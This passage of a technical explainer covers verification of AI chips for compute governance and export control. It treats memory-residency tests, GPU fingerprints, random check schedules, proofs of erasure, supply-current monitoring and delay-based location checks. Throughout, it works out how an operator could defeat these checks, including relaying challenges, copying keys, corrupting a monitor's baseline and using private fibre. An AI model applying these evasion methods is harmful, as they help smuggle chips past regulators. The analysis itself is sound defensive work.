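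The published result leaves some doubt about that. Reading 60 GB over PCIe should take 920 ms longer than reading it from HBM, but the reported gap is "more than 350 ms". If the gap was close to 350 ms, each challenge can have read only a sample of the data, about 23 GB. Sampling is enough to expose an operator who moves all the data out of HBM, but one who moves only 6 GB, a tenth of the data, would slow only about a tenth of the reads and answer about 35 ms late. The Verifier would catch this only if its deadline were less than 35 ms above the normal time.

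### Forwarding the nonces instead

The operator receives the random data when the Verifier loads it, and can copy it to a second GPU before a challenge arrives. Server A then has to forward only the challenge's nonces to server B, whose GPU does the hashing and returns a digest of perhaps 32 bytes. A thousand 16-byte nonces total 16 kilobytes, which one network port sends in a third of a microsecond. The relay again adds 3 ms, whereas fetching the data during the challenge would have added 1,200 ms.

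The slack formula shows how far away the second GPU can be. Suppose the Verifier's clock is beside server A, the honest H100 needs 17.9 ms to read 60 GB once, and the deadline is 1 ms later, at 18.9 ms. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* gives the memory bandwidth of Rubin, a newer NVIDIA GPU, as 22 TB/s.

| Hardware that holds a copy | Time needed | Slack | Greatest distance over fibre |
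|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 17.9 ms | 1.0 ms | 100 km |
| Two H100s, each taking half the nonces | 9.0 ms | 9.9 ms | 990 km |
| One Rubin GPU | 2.7 ms | 16.2 ms | 1,620 km |

The real test takes longer, because scattered reads are slower than one continuous read and hashing adds time. This helps the attacker, since a faster GPU saves more time on a longer task. A looser deadline helps even more. A Verifier who set the deadline in the middle of the 350 ms gap would allow 175 ms of slack, enough for a relay to an identical H100 17,500 km away. The wide gap makes it easy to distinguish HBM from main memory, but it doesn't help detect a relay to another GPU's HBM.

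Monfared and colleagues accept outsourcing to an identical GPU. The test still resists relays fairly well if the aim is only to show that a certain class of hardware is committing its memory. If every declared GPU receives different random data, the operator must reserve 60 GB of fast memory somewhere for each one. An 80 GB H100 can stand in for only one other H100, so relaying within a fleet of identical GPUs frees no memory.

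Newer hardware weakens this defence. A Rubin GPU has 288 GB of memory, so it can hold four sets of challenge data. Judged by bandwidth alone, it could read all four in 11 ms and answer on time for four H100s, even if the Verifier challenged them all at once. Giving up a Rubin GPU to free four H100s would not be worthwhile for most operators, but it might be for one who has already moved those H100s somewhere they are not allowed.

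### Rounding differences between GPU models

To stop other kinds of hardware from answering, Monfared and colleagues add their rounding fingerprint, which identifies a GPU's model but not the individual card. Floating-point arithmetic keeps only a limited number of digits and rounds after each step, so the order of the steps affects the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01.

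GPUs add up long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the chip's design and on NVIDIA's mathematical libraries. Clifford, Schlögl and their colleagues had found that the resulting rounding errors are stable for each model of GPU. In the residency test, the GPU runs a fixed set of calculations in several arrangements, collects the errors and hashes them into an identifier, which it uses as a key to scramble the challenge data. A different model of GPU would compute a different identifier and therefore the wrong digest.

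The fingerprint may not even prove which model of accelerator is in use. The input to the calculations is fixed, so an operator can run them once on a borrowed H100, save the identifier and reuse it on any other hardware. Monfared and colleagues concede that the fingerprint is not a secure binding to the hardware. Using a new input for each challenge would make a saved identifier useless, but the operator could still forward that input to a real H100.

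A finished AI model can retain a related trace. In November 2026 the researcher Will Depue examined the published parameters, or weights, of several Chinese models. Before training, a GPU fills the weights with pseudorandom numbers, in a pattern that depends on how many multiprocessors share the work. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* lists 132 multiprocessors for NVIDIA's Hopper chips and 148 or 152 for two groups of its newer Blackwell chips. Fakti.bg's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets* reports that Depue reproduced 445 rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's starting weights exactly on a Blackwell B300, but not on an H100. His results also matched the disclosed hardware of 24 other models.

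That is good evidence about the family of chip that created those weights, but it does not identify the exact variant, the card or the country. The method would not work for long against a developer who knows about it, because the match disappeared when the researchers changed the number of multiprocessors or threads. A developer could presumably choose settings that imitate a permitted chip.

### Topology certificates

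The layout of a GPU's memory gives a more detailed signature. A multiprocessor reaches nearby parts of the memory system slightly sooner than distant ones. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, from June 2026, turns these delays into a table with a row for each multiprocessor and a column for each region of memory. Its measurement program needs no special privileges, so a customer can run it on a rented GPU. The program times one multiprocessor at a time so that they don't slow each other down.

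The researchers rented five GPUs, each a different model. To identify the class of hardware, they read 64 locations spread across the memory, bypassing the caches, and looked for groups of multiprocessors with similar delays.

| GPU | Multiprocessors | Grouping found | Extra delay between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 80 | None | None |
| H200 | 132 | 66 and 66 | 31 cycles |
| B200 | 148 | 74 and 74 | 30 cycles |

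The B200's two groups correspond to the two pieces of silicon in its package. The extra delay is about 15 nanoseconds, more than 300 times the usual drift measured on another Blackwell card, an RTX 5090, during six hours at full load. A provider who charges for a B200 but supplies an H200 would therefore be easy to catch, if the customer receives the real measurements.

The certificates are also meant to recognise an individual chip, but the researchers tested this on only two cards, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. They took the delay pattern of each of the cards' 358 multiprocessors, removed differences in overall speed, and matched it to the most similar pattern among the rest. Every match came from the same card, which is the basis for the headline result of 100 per cent correct classification across Blackwell chips. The cards are different products with 170 and 188 multiprocessors, so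 a Verifier could tell them apart by counting multiprocessors. The researchers say the result does not establish that two cards of the same model can be separated.

The fingerprint does not defeat a relay attack. They argue that it does because a substitute GPU would not have the enrolled chip's pattern of delays, but a provider who has seen the enrolled chip's table once can submit the same numbers again with a little noise added. This is possible because the GPU measures the delays with its own clock and software on the provider's machine passes them on. The residency test avoids this problem because the Verifier holds the clock and the answer depends on fresh nonces.

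### Telling two identical GPUs apart

Cards of the same model differ in their cache delays. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, mapped the delay from each of an L40's 142 multiprocessors to the card's shared cache, then did the same for a second L40. Individual delays on the first card ranged from 222 to 339 cycles, with measurement noise below 0.01 cycles. The two cards' average delays were almost equal, at 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but their maps had a correlation of only 0.63, and a classifier told the cards apart every time.

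Alpay and Başaran think the difference comes partly from small variations in manufacturing and partly from disabled multiprocessors. NVIDIA disables two of the 144 multiprocessors on each L40's chip, so only 10,296 combinations are possible. If all were equally likely, a fleet of 512 L40s would contain about 13 pairs of cards with the same two disabled, and a Verifier would have to rely on the manufacturing variations to tell the cards in each pair apart. Two cards are too few to show whether those variations are large enough.

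The maps barely changed during an hour at full load, but the finer detail depended on what the GPU was doing. A classifier was trained on an idle L40 to recognise which multiprocessor had produced a measurement, and it was right 99.2 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 8.5 per cent under load, and retraining on measurements taken under load brought it back to 91.4 per cent. A Verifier would therefore need records for each state the GPU might be in.

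*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) reports the largest test on AI accelerators so far, which used 24 H200s. Tee and Happel wanted to replace signing keys, which a chip's owner might extract. They refined a method by Hohentanner and colleagues in which the GPU's multiprocessors race one another.

1. The Verifier sends a random seed that determines which thread on each multiprocessor takes part in each round and how long it waits first.
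2. The chosen threads all try to read a shared counter and add 1 to it.
3. Each thread records the number it read, which shows its place in the race.
4. The GPU repeats this over many rounds and returns all the numbers as its fingerprint.
5. The Verifier adds up the differences between this fingerprint and each one on record for the same seed, and picks the chip with the smallest total.

Small physical differences affect the outcome, so each chip produces its own pattern. A new seed changes the pattern, so the operator cannot reuse an old answer. Tee and Happel ran the program 10 times on each GPU with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. They used eight of every ten runs as the record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time. When they took the better match from two runs, they made no mistakes, which is compatible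 with a true accuracy as low as 98.5 per cent.

El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (November 2026) described an H200 experiment, apparently this one, as a way to confirm that a chip reporting its location is the one approved for export. The method is not ready for that. Every GPU in the test was on record, and the program only had to pick the nearest of 24. It would still pick one of them if given an unknown H200. A real check needs a limit on how much a fingerprint may differ from the one on record, and some honest runs differed a lot from others on the same chip. Tee and Happel have also not yet shown that a fingerprint survives transport, restarts, temperature changes and years of use.

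Timing is a second difficulty. A run takes about 2.9 seconds, and Tee and Happel don't report how much this varies. An operator who has moved the right chip abroad can forward the seed to it and get a correct fingerprint, so a verifier can detect the move only if the response misses the deadline. Making the program 1 per cent faster, perhaps by overclocking the chip, would save about 29 ms, enough for a signal to travel over fibre to a chip 2,900 km away and back.

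The fingerprint has an advantage over a signing key because it has no short secret to steal and copy. To fake it, the operator would have to predict the outcome of the races from a model of the chip, and nobody has shown whether this is possible. A delay map like Alpay and Başaran's might be a good start for such a model, since a multiprocessor closer to the counter should tend to win.

Making the records would also be a lot of work. The Verifier can use each seed only once per chip, and needs about eight recorded runs per seed. A daily check over five years uses 1,825 seeds, which means 14,600 runs, or nearly 12 hours of GPU time per chip. Recording enough runs for hourly checks would take nearly 12 days per chip. Tee and Happel propose recording the runs before the chips are sold. For H200s already in data centres, an inspector would have to record them on site with the server disconnected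 from every network.

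## Scheduling checks so that devices cannot be switched around them

Even a perfect fingerprint would describe a chip only at the moment of the check. In the earlier switch-during-check example, the operator ran the approved image only around the daily noon check, so a better test of each answer would not have exposed him. The Verifier has to plan the checks as a series, so that an operator who complies only when challenged will eventually fail one.

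### The gap between check and use

Security researchers call the general problem "time of check to time of use" (TOCTOU), meaning that something changes after a program checks it but before anyone relies on the result. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) describes malware that infects a small device, does its work and erases itself before the next attestation, so ordinary attestation finds nothing wrong. With the paper's remedy, RATA, the next attestation shows that the malware was there. But RATA tracks changes to one device's software, so it would not reveal that the owner had left that device idle and done the forbidden work on another.

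Loading an AI model can also leave a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap. A server's main processor usually checks the hash of the model's weights before copying them to the GPU, and an attacker may be able to change them during the copy. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) proposes computing the hash on the GPU that will run the model. This closes the gap during copying and cuts the time needed to check a large model from minutes to seconds. On current hardware, though, the method is not backed by hardware attestation, and an operator could still load different weights after the check.

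For AI servers, three kinds of switching matter, and each needs a different defence.

| What happens between checks | What defeats it |
|---|---|
| The operator uses another device or program, and has the declared one in place only for checks | Check times that he cannot predict, and a deadline too short for putting the declared one back |
| One device answers for several | Simultaneous challenges, with different incompressible data on every device |
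| The operator moves the challenge data elsewhere and brings it back just in time | A deadline shorter than the time needed to bring it back |

### A deadline shorter than the switch back

Surprise achieves nothing if the operator can restore the declared arrangement after the challenge arrives. Let $T$ be the shortest time in which he can do so. He still has to compute the answer, which takes at least $t_a$, so he passes if $T + t_a \le D$. The Verifier therefore needs

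$s = D - t_a < T$

This is the slack from the relay calculation, now compared with a restoration time instead of a signal's journey.

Bringing a GPU back from another country takes days, and restarting a server with different software usually takes minutes. A deadline of a few seconds rules out both. Data moves much faster. An operator who has moved an H100's 60 GB of challenge data to main memory needs at least 938 ms to bring it back, but only 133 ms if he stored it on a neighbouring GPU. The deadline with 175 ms of slack in the earlier relay example would leave enough time to retrieve the data from a neighbouring GPU. The Verifier can prevent this by filling the neighbouring GPUs with challenge data too.

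The less data an operator has moved to main memory, the faster they can restore it. For example, they can restore 6 GB in 94 ms. The Verifier should therefore first decide how much misused memory would matter, then base the deadline on the time needed to restore that amount.

### Random check times

Monfared and colleagues draw the time between checks uniformly from 0 to 120 seconds, with an average of 60 seconds. If an operator begins a forbidden task immediately after a check and has everything back in place 10 seconds later, the probability that the next check falls within those 10 seconds is 10/120, or about 8 per cent.

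An exponential distribution with the same 60-second average gives a different result:

$1 - e^{-10/60} \approx 0.154$

The Verifier now catches the switch 15 per cent of the time, without making any more checks.

The difference comes from what the operator can infer from the time since the last check. If $t$ seconds have passed without a check, the chance per second of one arriving is $1/(120-t)$ under the uniform schedule. It starts at 1 in 120, reaches 1 in 60 after a minute, and is 1 in 10 when ten seconds remain. The operator is safest just after a check, and he knows when that is because he answers the checks. Under the exponential schedule, the chance stays at 1 in 60 however long he has waited.

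This agrees with results on FlipIt, a game in which an attacker and a defender repeatedly take control of the same resource. According to *QFlip* (2019), learning when the opponent last moved doesn't help a player if the times between the opponent's moves are exponentially distributed. If the opponent moves at regular intervals, the best reply is to move right after each of the opponent's moves.

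The difference grows when the operator repeats the switch. If he makes one 10-second switch after each of $k$ checks, the chance of catching him at least once is $1-(11/12)^k$ for the uniform schedule and $1-e^{-k/6}$ for the exponential one.

| Switches, each begun right after a check | Uniform, 0 to 120 s | Exponential, average 60 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 15% |
| 5 | 35% | 57% |
| 10 | 58% | 81% |
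| 20 | 82% | 96% |
| 35 | 95% | 99.7% |

The Verifier has a 95 per cent chance of having caught the operator after 35 switches with the uniform schedule and after 18 with the exponential one. The operator gets an average of 115 seconds of forbidden use before the first detection under the uniform schedule, and 60 seconds under the exponential. An exponential schedule that averages one check every two minutes protects against these short switches about as well as a uniform schedule that averages one a minute.

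Monfared and colleagues found "no practical advantage" in exponential intervals and preferred uniform ones because these never leave a long gap. They are right if the operator switches at moments unrelated to the checks. A 10-second switch at a random moment meets a check 16 per cent of the time under the uniform schedule, slightly more often than under the exponential one. They are also right about long switches. A switch of 120 seconds or more always meets a check under the uniform schedule, while the exponential schedule misses a 120-second switch 14 per cent of the time. For switches that start right after a check, the uniform schedule becomes the better one at about 96 seconds.

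The exponential schedule is clearly better against an operator who can see the challenges arrive and switch quickly. Its weakness is the occasional long gap. With an average of one check a minute, about ten gaps a day last more than five minutes, although the operator can't tell in advance which ones. A Verifier that needs a guaranteed maximum can cap the exponential intervals at five minutes, which hardly changes the average.

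### What hiding costs the attacker

To avoid random checks, an attacker has to give up some of the time he could have spent on the forbidden activity. *POWERALERT* (Fawaz, Noureddine and Sanders, 2017) simulates this trade-off. Its system is a separate box that sends a computer a newly generated checking program at exponentially distributed times and measures the current the processor draws while running it. Extra computation by an attacker should increase that current.

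In one model, the attacker sees every check, but the verifier can't distinguish a clean computer from one whose attacker is inactive. In a simulation of ten days with checks every one to three minutes on average, an attacker who wanted to stay hidden had to be inactive for up to 70 per cent of the time. When checks were infrequent, the attacker could stay active for longer with little risk.

The simulation also shows that frequent checks can't make up for covering too little memory in each one. Each check covered 2,331 bytes of a 200 MB kernel, so it had about a 1 in 90,000 chance of including any particular altered byte. One such check a minute for ten days would have only a 15 per cent chance of finding that byte, even if the attacker never tried to evade the checks. A memory challenge on a GPU can cover far more in a single check.

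### Challenging every device at once

Random timing does not stop one device from answering for several. If the Verifier challenges 64 servers one after another, a single clean server can answer each challenge in turn. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur analysed the same problem in networks where one computer pretends to be many. He showed that, without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, a verifier can tell the computers apart only by setting them all, at the same moment, a task that one of them could not do alone. If it sets the task at different times, a cheat can reuse the same resources for the next identity.

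Storage is well suited to this. The Verifier sends each of $n$ devices its own $b$ bits of random data, which the operator cannot compress, and then questions them all together. There are $2^{nb}$ possible sets of data. If the operator has only $M$ bits of memory in total, that memory can be in at most $2^M$ different states, and each state can reproduce at most one set of data. The share of data sets that he can reproduce in full is therefore at most

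$\dfrac{2^M}{2^{nb}} = 2^{-(nb-M)}$

An attacker who is missing 80 bits has less than a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of guessing them. The devices need different data because otherwise a single copy could serve all of them.

The argument limits total memory, so the result depends on the size of the challenge. The 64-server example has 512 H100s with 80 GB each. If each receives 60 GB of data, the total of 30,720 GB would fit into 384 GPUs, so by this count alone 128 could be missing. If each receives 79 GB, the data needs at least 506 GPUs, so at most six could be missing. GPUs with larger memories weaken the result. Douceur proved that a device with several times the resources of the weakest acceptable device can pass as that many devices, and a 288 GB Rubin GPU could hold three of these 79 GB sets.

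For devices to be checked at once, all the challenges and deadlines should fall well within 1.2 seconds. An H100 that has answered one challenge needs at least that long to load another 79 GB from main memory. The simplest arrangement is a single random schedule for the whole site, with extra checks on individual servers at other times.

Douceur points out that stored data lasts, so the verifier can keep asking about new excerpts and catch a cheater who passed the first round. But the data takes up most of the device's storage for as long as the checks continue. He suggests using valuable data as the challenge, encrypted with a different key for each device. That would help a storage service, but a GPU must decrypt its model weights to use them, and the decrypted copy would also take up memory.

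### Proofs of secure erasure

A challenge that fills nearly all of a device's memory also destroys whatever the operator kept there. A protocol that makes a device show it has overwritten its memory this way is called a proof of secure erasure. It is meant to remove malware or hidden data from use, not to prevent a forensic laboratory from recovering traces.

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) traces these protocols to Perito and Tsudik in 2010. In their protocol, the verifier sends as much random data as the device can hold, and the device returns a keyed hash of it. The key is the last bits to arrive, so the device cannot start hashing early and throw the data away. A protocol from 2011 sends only a short seed, from which the device generates the data, but the computation grows with the square of the memory size. A faster protocol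 from 2014 could provably erase only 1/32 of the memory.

All of these assumed that the device had no outside help, as Pioneer did for its checksum. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) proved that some such restriction is necessary, because no protocol can work if a helper may be arbitrarily close to the device. In *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024), Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues replaced isolation with a time limit. The device may communicate with a helper of unlimited power, provided the helper is too far away to help before the deadline for answering a question.

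Their simplest protocol has three phases.

1. The verifier sends $m$ blocks of random data, each $w$ bits long, and the device stores them.
2. The verifier asks for a randomly chosen block and times the reply. It does this $r$ times.
3. The verifier accepts if every block is correct and every reply was on time.

The security proof is another counting argument. Suppose the data consists of two one-bit blocks, so it can be 00, 01, 10 or 11. A cheating device has kept one of its two bits of memory for other uses, so the remaining memory can be in only two states. In each state, the device's prepared answers to the two questions match only one of the four possible values. It can therefore answer both questions correctly for at most two of the four.

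In general, if the cheat keeps back $y$ bits, it is fully prepared for at most a share $2^{-y}$ of all possible data. For the rest, it gets at least one of the $m$ blocks wrong. Its chance of passing is therefore at most

$\left(1-\dfrac{1}{m}\right)^r + 2^{-y}$

With billions of blocks, one wrong block would be very hard to find. Bursuc and colleagues therefore prove a stronger limit for a cheat that keeps back at least $m + w$ bits:

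$\left(1-\dfrac{k}{m}\right)^r + \dfrac{m(m+1)}{2^w}, \qquad k = \left\lceil \dfrac{y-m-w+1}{w} \right\rceil$

Here $k$ is the smallest number of blocks that the cheat must get wrong. For 60 GB in 32-byte blocks, a cheat that keeps back a tenth of the memory gets at least 9.6 per cent of the blocks wrong, and its chance of passing 69 questions is below 1 in 1,000. If it keeps back 1 per cent, the same confidence takes about 1,130 questions. The number of questions depends on the share of memory kept back and hardly at all on the total size. Gil-Pons and colleagues give a similar figure for a device with only 8 KB of memory. It takes 71 rounds to establish that the device has erased 90 per cent of its memory, with the same 1 in 1,000 chance of being fooled.

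They also ran seven erasure protocols on three microcontrollers, the largest with 440 KB of memory. The protocols worked, though slow devices needed several seconds, and none was best in every setting. A server with eight H100s has over a million times as much memory in its GPUs alone.

### Wiping a GB200 system

samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, reports experiments by Amodo Design, an engineering company, on wiping AI servers. The aim was to estimate the time for NVIDIA's GB200, in which a rack holds many compute trays, each with its own processors, GPUs and disks. Everything has to be full at the same moment, since an operator could otherwise move data from one disk or tray to the next, always ahead of the wipe.

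Sending enough random data to fill a rack, about 500 TB, would take two to three hours over a typical 400-gigabit link. Amodo instead used a method from Bursuc and colleagues in which the device generates the data from a seed. Each memory location $n$ receives a label, which depends on earlier labels $p_1$ to $p_j$:

$L(n) = H(n \,|\, L(p_1) \,|\, \dots \,|\, L(p_j))$

A cheating device could discard labels that are quick to recompute, so the device keeps only "robust" labels, each of which takes at least $\gamma$ hashes to recompute. The method requires $q < \gamma$, where $q$ is the most hashes the device can compute before the deadline.

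Filling 130 GiB takes 4.4 billion robust labels, but the device has to compute about 2,000 times as many and discard most of them, which would have taken 61 hours on the test processor. Splitting the memory into sections with smaller sets of labels made this much faster. The processor could compute 40,900 hashes within the 1 ms deadline, so Amodo set $\gamma$ to 65,536. Scaled up to a GB200 tray without its disks, the wipe would take about 43 minutes.

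Disks are far slower to wipe. A 1 TB drive advertised to write at 4,000 MB/s slowed sharply after about 12 GiB. It averaged 160 MiB/s and took about an hour and a half to fill. At that rate, wiping a tray with 15 TB of disks could take more than 24 hours. Writing to several disks in parallel or keeping storage outside the trays might help.

| | Result or estimate |
|---|---|
| Main and GPU memory of a GB200 tray | About 43 minutes |
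| The same with 15 TB of disks | Possibly more than 24 hours |
| Operating system, drivers and keys | Not wiped; the target is under 1 GiB in total |
| Memory in network switches and other equipment | No method yet |

A daily wipe of 43 minutes would take up 3 per cent of the tray's time. If the wipe included the disks, even a weekly one would take up about one day in seven. The unwiped remainder is small, but 1 GiB could hold about a billion one-byte model parameters, enough for a small model or for changes to apply to a large model after the wipe.

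The 1 ms deadline is a bigger concern. It prevents the test processor from recomputing labels, but a processor that hashes 1.7 times as fast would have time to do so. A reply from another machine in the same data centre can also arrive in much less than 1 ms, so the Verifier has to wipe every machine within reach at the same time, or cut or tap the links between them.

### Keeping memory full during work

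A wipe interrupts the server's work. Memory-exhaustion protocols would instead keep the memory occupied all the time, leaving room for an approved computation and little else. In the simplest version, no workload is approved, so the GPU only fills its memory with random-looking data and answers timed questions about it. The questions are spaced so closely that the GPU has no time for other work.

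This is still an unproved sketch with serious gaps. The server's main processor and disks could help store or recompute the data, so the task must suit the GPU so well that using the other hardware would make the answer late. It is unclear whether an H100 is fast enough for that. Filling the memory also doesn't prevent all computation, because some algorithms can use occupied memory and restore its contents afterwards.

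Useful work is harder to include. To run an approved language model, the GPU would have to keep its working data scrambled and execute a program that the operator could not decipher. Program obfuscation, the cryptography for this, is far too slow for a large model, and its strongest form is impossible in general. Having both sides supervise the installation of the approved software would be much simpler.

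### Monitoring the GPU's supply current

Random checks always leave gaps between them, but a physical measurement can run continuously. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power cable of an H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The operator declares what the GPU will do. The monitor is trained on the current drawn during that work and raises an alarm when the current doesn't match, so it needs no examples of forbidden training. Classifiers trained on such examples can miss training that is disguised in unfamiliar ways, and Kimpson cites an earlier one whose detection rate fell to 43 per cent.

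The declared work was running a language model and sitting idle. A program scored successive 5-second stretches of current by how unusual they were, and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive scores exceeded a threshold. On the test day, the GPU ran 188 complete episodes of hidden training during declared work, lasting from 5.1 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them. An alarm was already active when 47 of the episodes began, and the median delay for the other 141 was 3.0 seconds. Even so, the monitor did far better than the random schedules above, which catch a 10-second switch 8 to 15 per cent of the time.

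The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 512 GPUs would produce about 1,400 false alarms a day, although an estimate from one alarm is rough. A model was in use for less than half an hour of the false-alarm test, and the GPU was idle for the rest. An alarm also shows only that work was undeclared, and the cause could be a harmless program that the operator forgot to list.

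A monitor's reliability depends on its baseline recording of declared work. Omissions from the recording are usually obvious. For example, a monitor whose baseline contained no idle time was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the GPU was idle.

A corrupted baseline is more dangerous because the monitor can miss real training without raising alarms. The threshold is set so that 5 per cent of a calibration recording scores above it. When Kimpson added 18 stretches of training, 90 seconds in all, to the 340 stretches in that recording, the threshold rose. The monitor then detected none of the hidden training that most resembled declared work, and it raised no extra alarms on declared work. The program learns what normal current looks like from the other part of the baseline. When training made up 7 per cent of that part, the program failed to flag a separate run of the same kind of training.

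The Verifier should therefore witness the baseline recording and make sure that no training can run during it. The recording should also span several days, because a monitor using a short baseline from one day flagged 29 per cent of the same declared work on other days. Afterwards, the Verifier can test the monitor by running known training on the GPU. This test has to resemble the forbidden work that would be hardest to notice, because with the raised threshold the monitor still flagged more than 99 per cent of ordinary training while missing the hidden run.

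Kimpson used one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The simulated operator did not adapt to the monitor. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a cluster where many models serve changing numbers of users. The probe also measures only the GPU it is attached to, so an undeclared GPU elsewhere could do the forbidden training without affecting the reading.

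## Checking a chip's location by network delay

Delay-based location verification can establish a chip's rough location from hundreds of kilometres away, using the same speed limit as distance bounding. A government that has approved the export of thousands of chips could use it to check whether they are still in the approved countries. Current probes and the strictest time limits are impractical for this, because a probe has to be clamped to the GPU it measures and the time limits need a clock beside the server. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compared several location verification methods in *Location Verification for AI Chips* and judged the delay-based one the most promising.

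### Three servers and one chip

The Verifier sets up landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places, and records each chip's identity key and declared site.

1. A landmark server sends the chip a nonce and starts its clock.
2. The chip signs the nonce and returns the signature.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the recorded key.
4. They repeat this several times, and the server keeps the shortest round-trip time, because congestion can only lengthen a trip.
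5. The Verifier turns the shortest time from each server into a greatest possible distance and looks for places that satisfy all the limits.

The signing chip's greatest possible distance is calculated in the same way as a relay partner's, but with the whole round-trip time in place of the slack. A reply within 10 ms means the chip is within 1,500 km at the speed of light in a vacuum, or about 1,000 km at the speed of light in fibre.

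Suppose an operator has declared that a GPU is in Kuala Lumpur. The Verifier uses landmarks in three nearby cities to check whether the GPU might really be in Jakarta or Shenzhen.

| Landmark | Shortest round trip | Limit in a vacuum | Limit in fibre | Distance to Kuala Lumpur | Distance to Jakarta | Distance to Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km | 320 km | 900 km | 2,600 km |
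| Bangkok | 16 ms | 2,400 km | 1,600 km | 1,190 km | 2,330 km | 1,740 km |
| Ho Chi Minh City | 18 ms | 2,700 km | 1,800 km | 1,010 km | 1,890 km | 1,530 km |

The answer to Singapore is enough by itself to rule out Shenzhen, the rest of mainland China and the island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. Jakarta satisfies all three vacuum limits, so the Verifier can't use them to exclude it. The fibre limits for Bangkok and Ho Chi Minh City exclude Jakarta, but only if the operator has no radio link faster than fibre.

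The measured time includes the time the chip takes to sign. If signing took 6 of the 10 ms, the signals travelled for only 4 ms and the chip is within 600 km. But the Verifier can subtract those 6 ms only if nobody could sign faster with that key. If the operator can sign in 1 ms, the true limit is 1,350 km. Not subtracting any signing time is safe, but the limit can then be too large to be useful. A virtual TPM that takes 300 ms to produce a quote gives a limit of 45,000 km, more than the circumference of the Earth.

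The chip therefore needs a way to respond quickly. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest that manufacturers add one in a firmware update, with a secret key for each chip and a small interface for communicating with landmark servers. They report that a rudimentary version already works on NVIDIA's H100.

### Late answers and fast routes

An operator can make a chip seem farther from the landmark by holding back its answer or sending it by a roundabout route. Whether this helps the operator depends on how the Verifier treats late answers. If the GPU has to answer a landmark in Singapore within 10 ms, extra delay can only make it fail. If the Verifier treats late answers as inconclusive, a chip in Shenzhen can wait 40 ms before replying and be mistaken for one that is where it should be but has a poor connection. The operator should therefore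 have to show that the chip is near enough, and investigate or improve the connection if the answers arrive too late to show it.

A fast connection can sometimes make a chip seem nearer than it is, although added delay never can. Avellar and Grunewald warn that operators could shorten response times with dark fibre, which is unused cable that a company can lease for its own traffic. This is a risk when the Verifier estimates distance from the usual speed of internet traffic, which is slowed by detours and queues.

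For example, suppose a Verifier has found that each millisecond of round-trip time usually corresponds to 50 km. A smuggler connects a chip in Shenzhen to Singapore by a private cable along the shortest route, which gives a round-trip time of 26 ms. The Verifier estimates that the chip is 1,300 km away, which is half the true distance and much too close to be in China. The vacuum limit for 26 ms is 3,900 km, which correctly does not rule out Shenzhen.

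The speed of light gives a safe limit on the chip's distance, but the limit is tight only if a landmark is nearby. A data centre in Hanoi is about 130 km from the Chinese border. To show that a chip there is not in China, a landmark in the same city would have to receive an answer in less than about 0.9 ms, including the time taken to sign it. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of landmarks near places with a high risk of smuggling. The landmarks also need protection, because an attacker who controls one can report a shorter time than it measured.

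### What an operator can still do

| What the operator does | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Moves the GPU to Shenzhen and leaves a computer in Kuala Lumpur to forward challenges | Fails: an answer to Singapore takes at least 17.3 ms |
| Copies the GPU's key to a computer in Kuala Lumpur and moves the GPU | Passes |
| Leaves the GPU in place and does forbidden work on undeclared GPUs elsewhere | Passes |
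| Leaves the GPU in place and rents it to a customer in China | Passes |
| Switches the GPU off or keeps it in a warehouse | No answer |

The relay in the first row defeats ordinary attestation but not a delay check, because the challenge and the signature still have to travel to and from the distant GPU. To beat a well-designed check, the operator has to extract a key from each GPU he wants to move. That is harder than borrowing another GPU's report, as Chuang and colleagues did, but the GPU's owner may still be able to do it. Tee and Happel designed their fingerprints to counter attacks by the owner.

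A more ordinary problem is that a chip can't answer until someone has installed it and connected it to a network, so the method gives no information during shipping and storage. This gap is serious because, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, investigations have found that smuggling typically happens in transit, when a shell company relabels the chips and sends them on.

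A Verifier with a registry of exported chips can narrow the gap by requiring each chip to report from its declared site within, say, three months of sale. It could then identify the chips that never report, few of which would have an innocent explanation such as hardware failure. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs in which about 0.45 per cent a year needed replacing. At that rate, a fleet of 512 would need two or three replacements a year.

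They also propose random return requests, which give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send a particular chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate. This works even for chips that are switched off. If an operator has smuggled 51 of 512 GPUs, 20 random requests have about an 88 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The embassy staff would have to check that the chip is genuine, since an owner could put the requested chip's serial number on a different chip.

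### Measured accuracy

The clearest published test, in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, used public internet-measurement services as landmarks. The researchers measured round-trip times to a rented GPU server and checked whether they were consistent with the true site and 11 false ones around the world. The times were consistent with the true site and ruled out nine of the false ones. The other two remained possible, which would matter if either were in a forbidden country.

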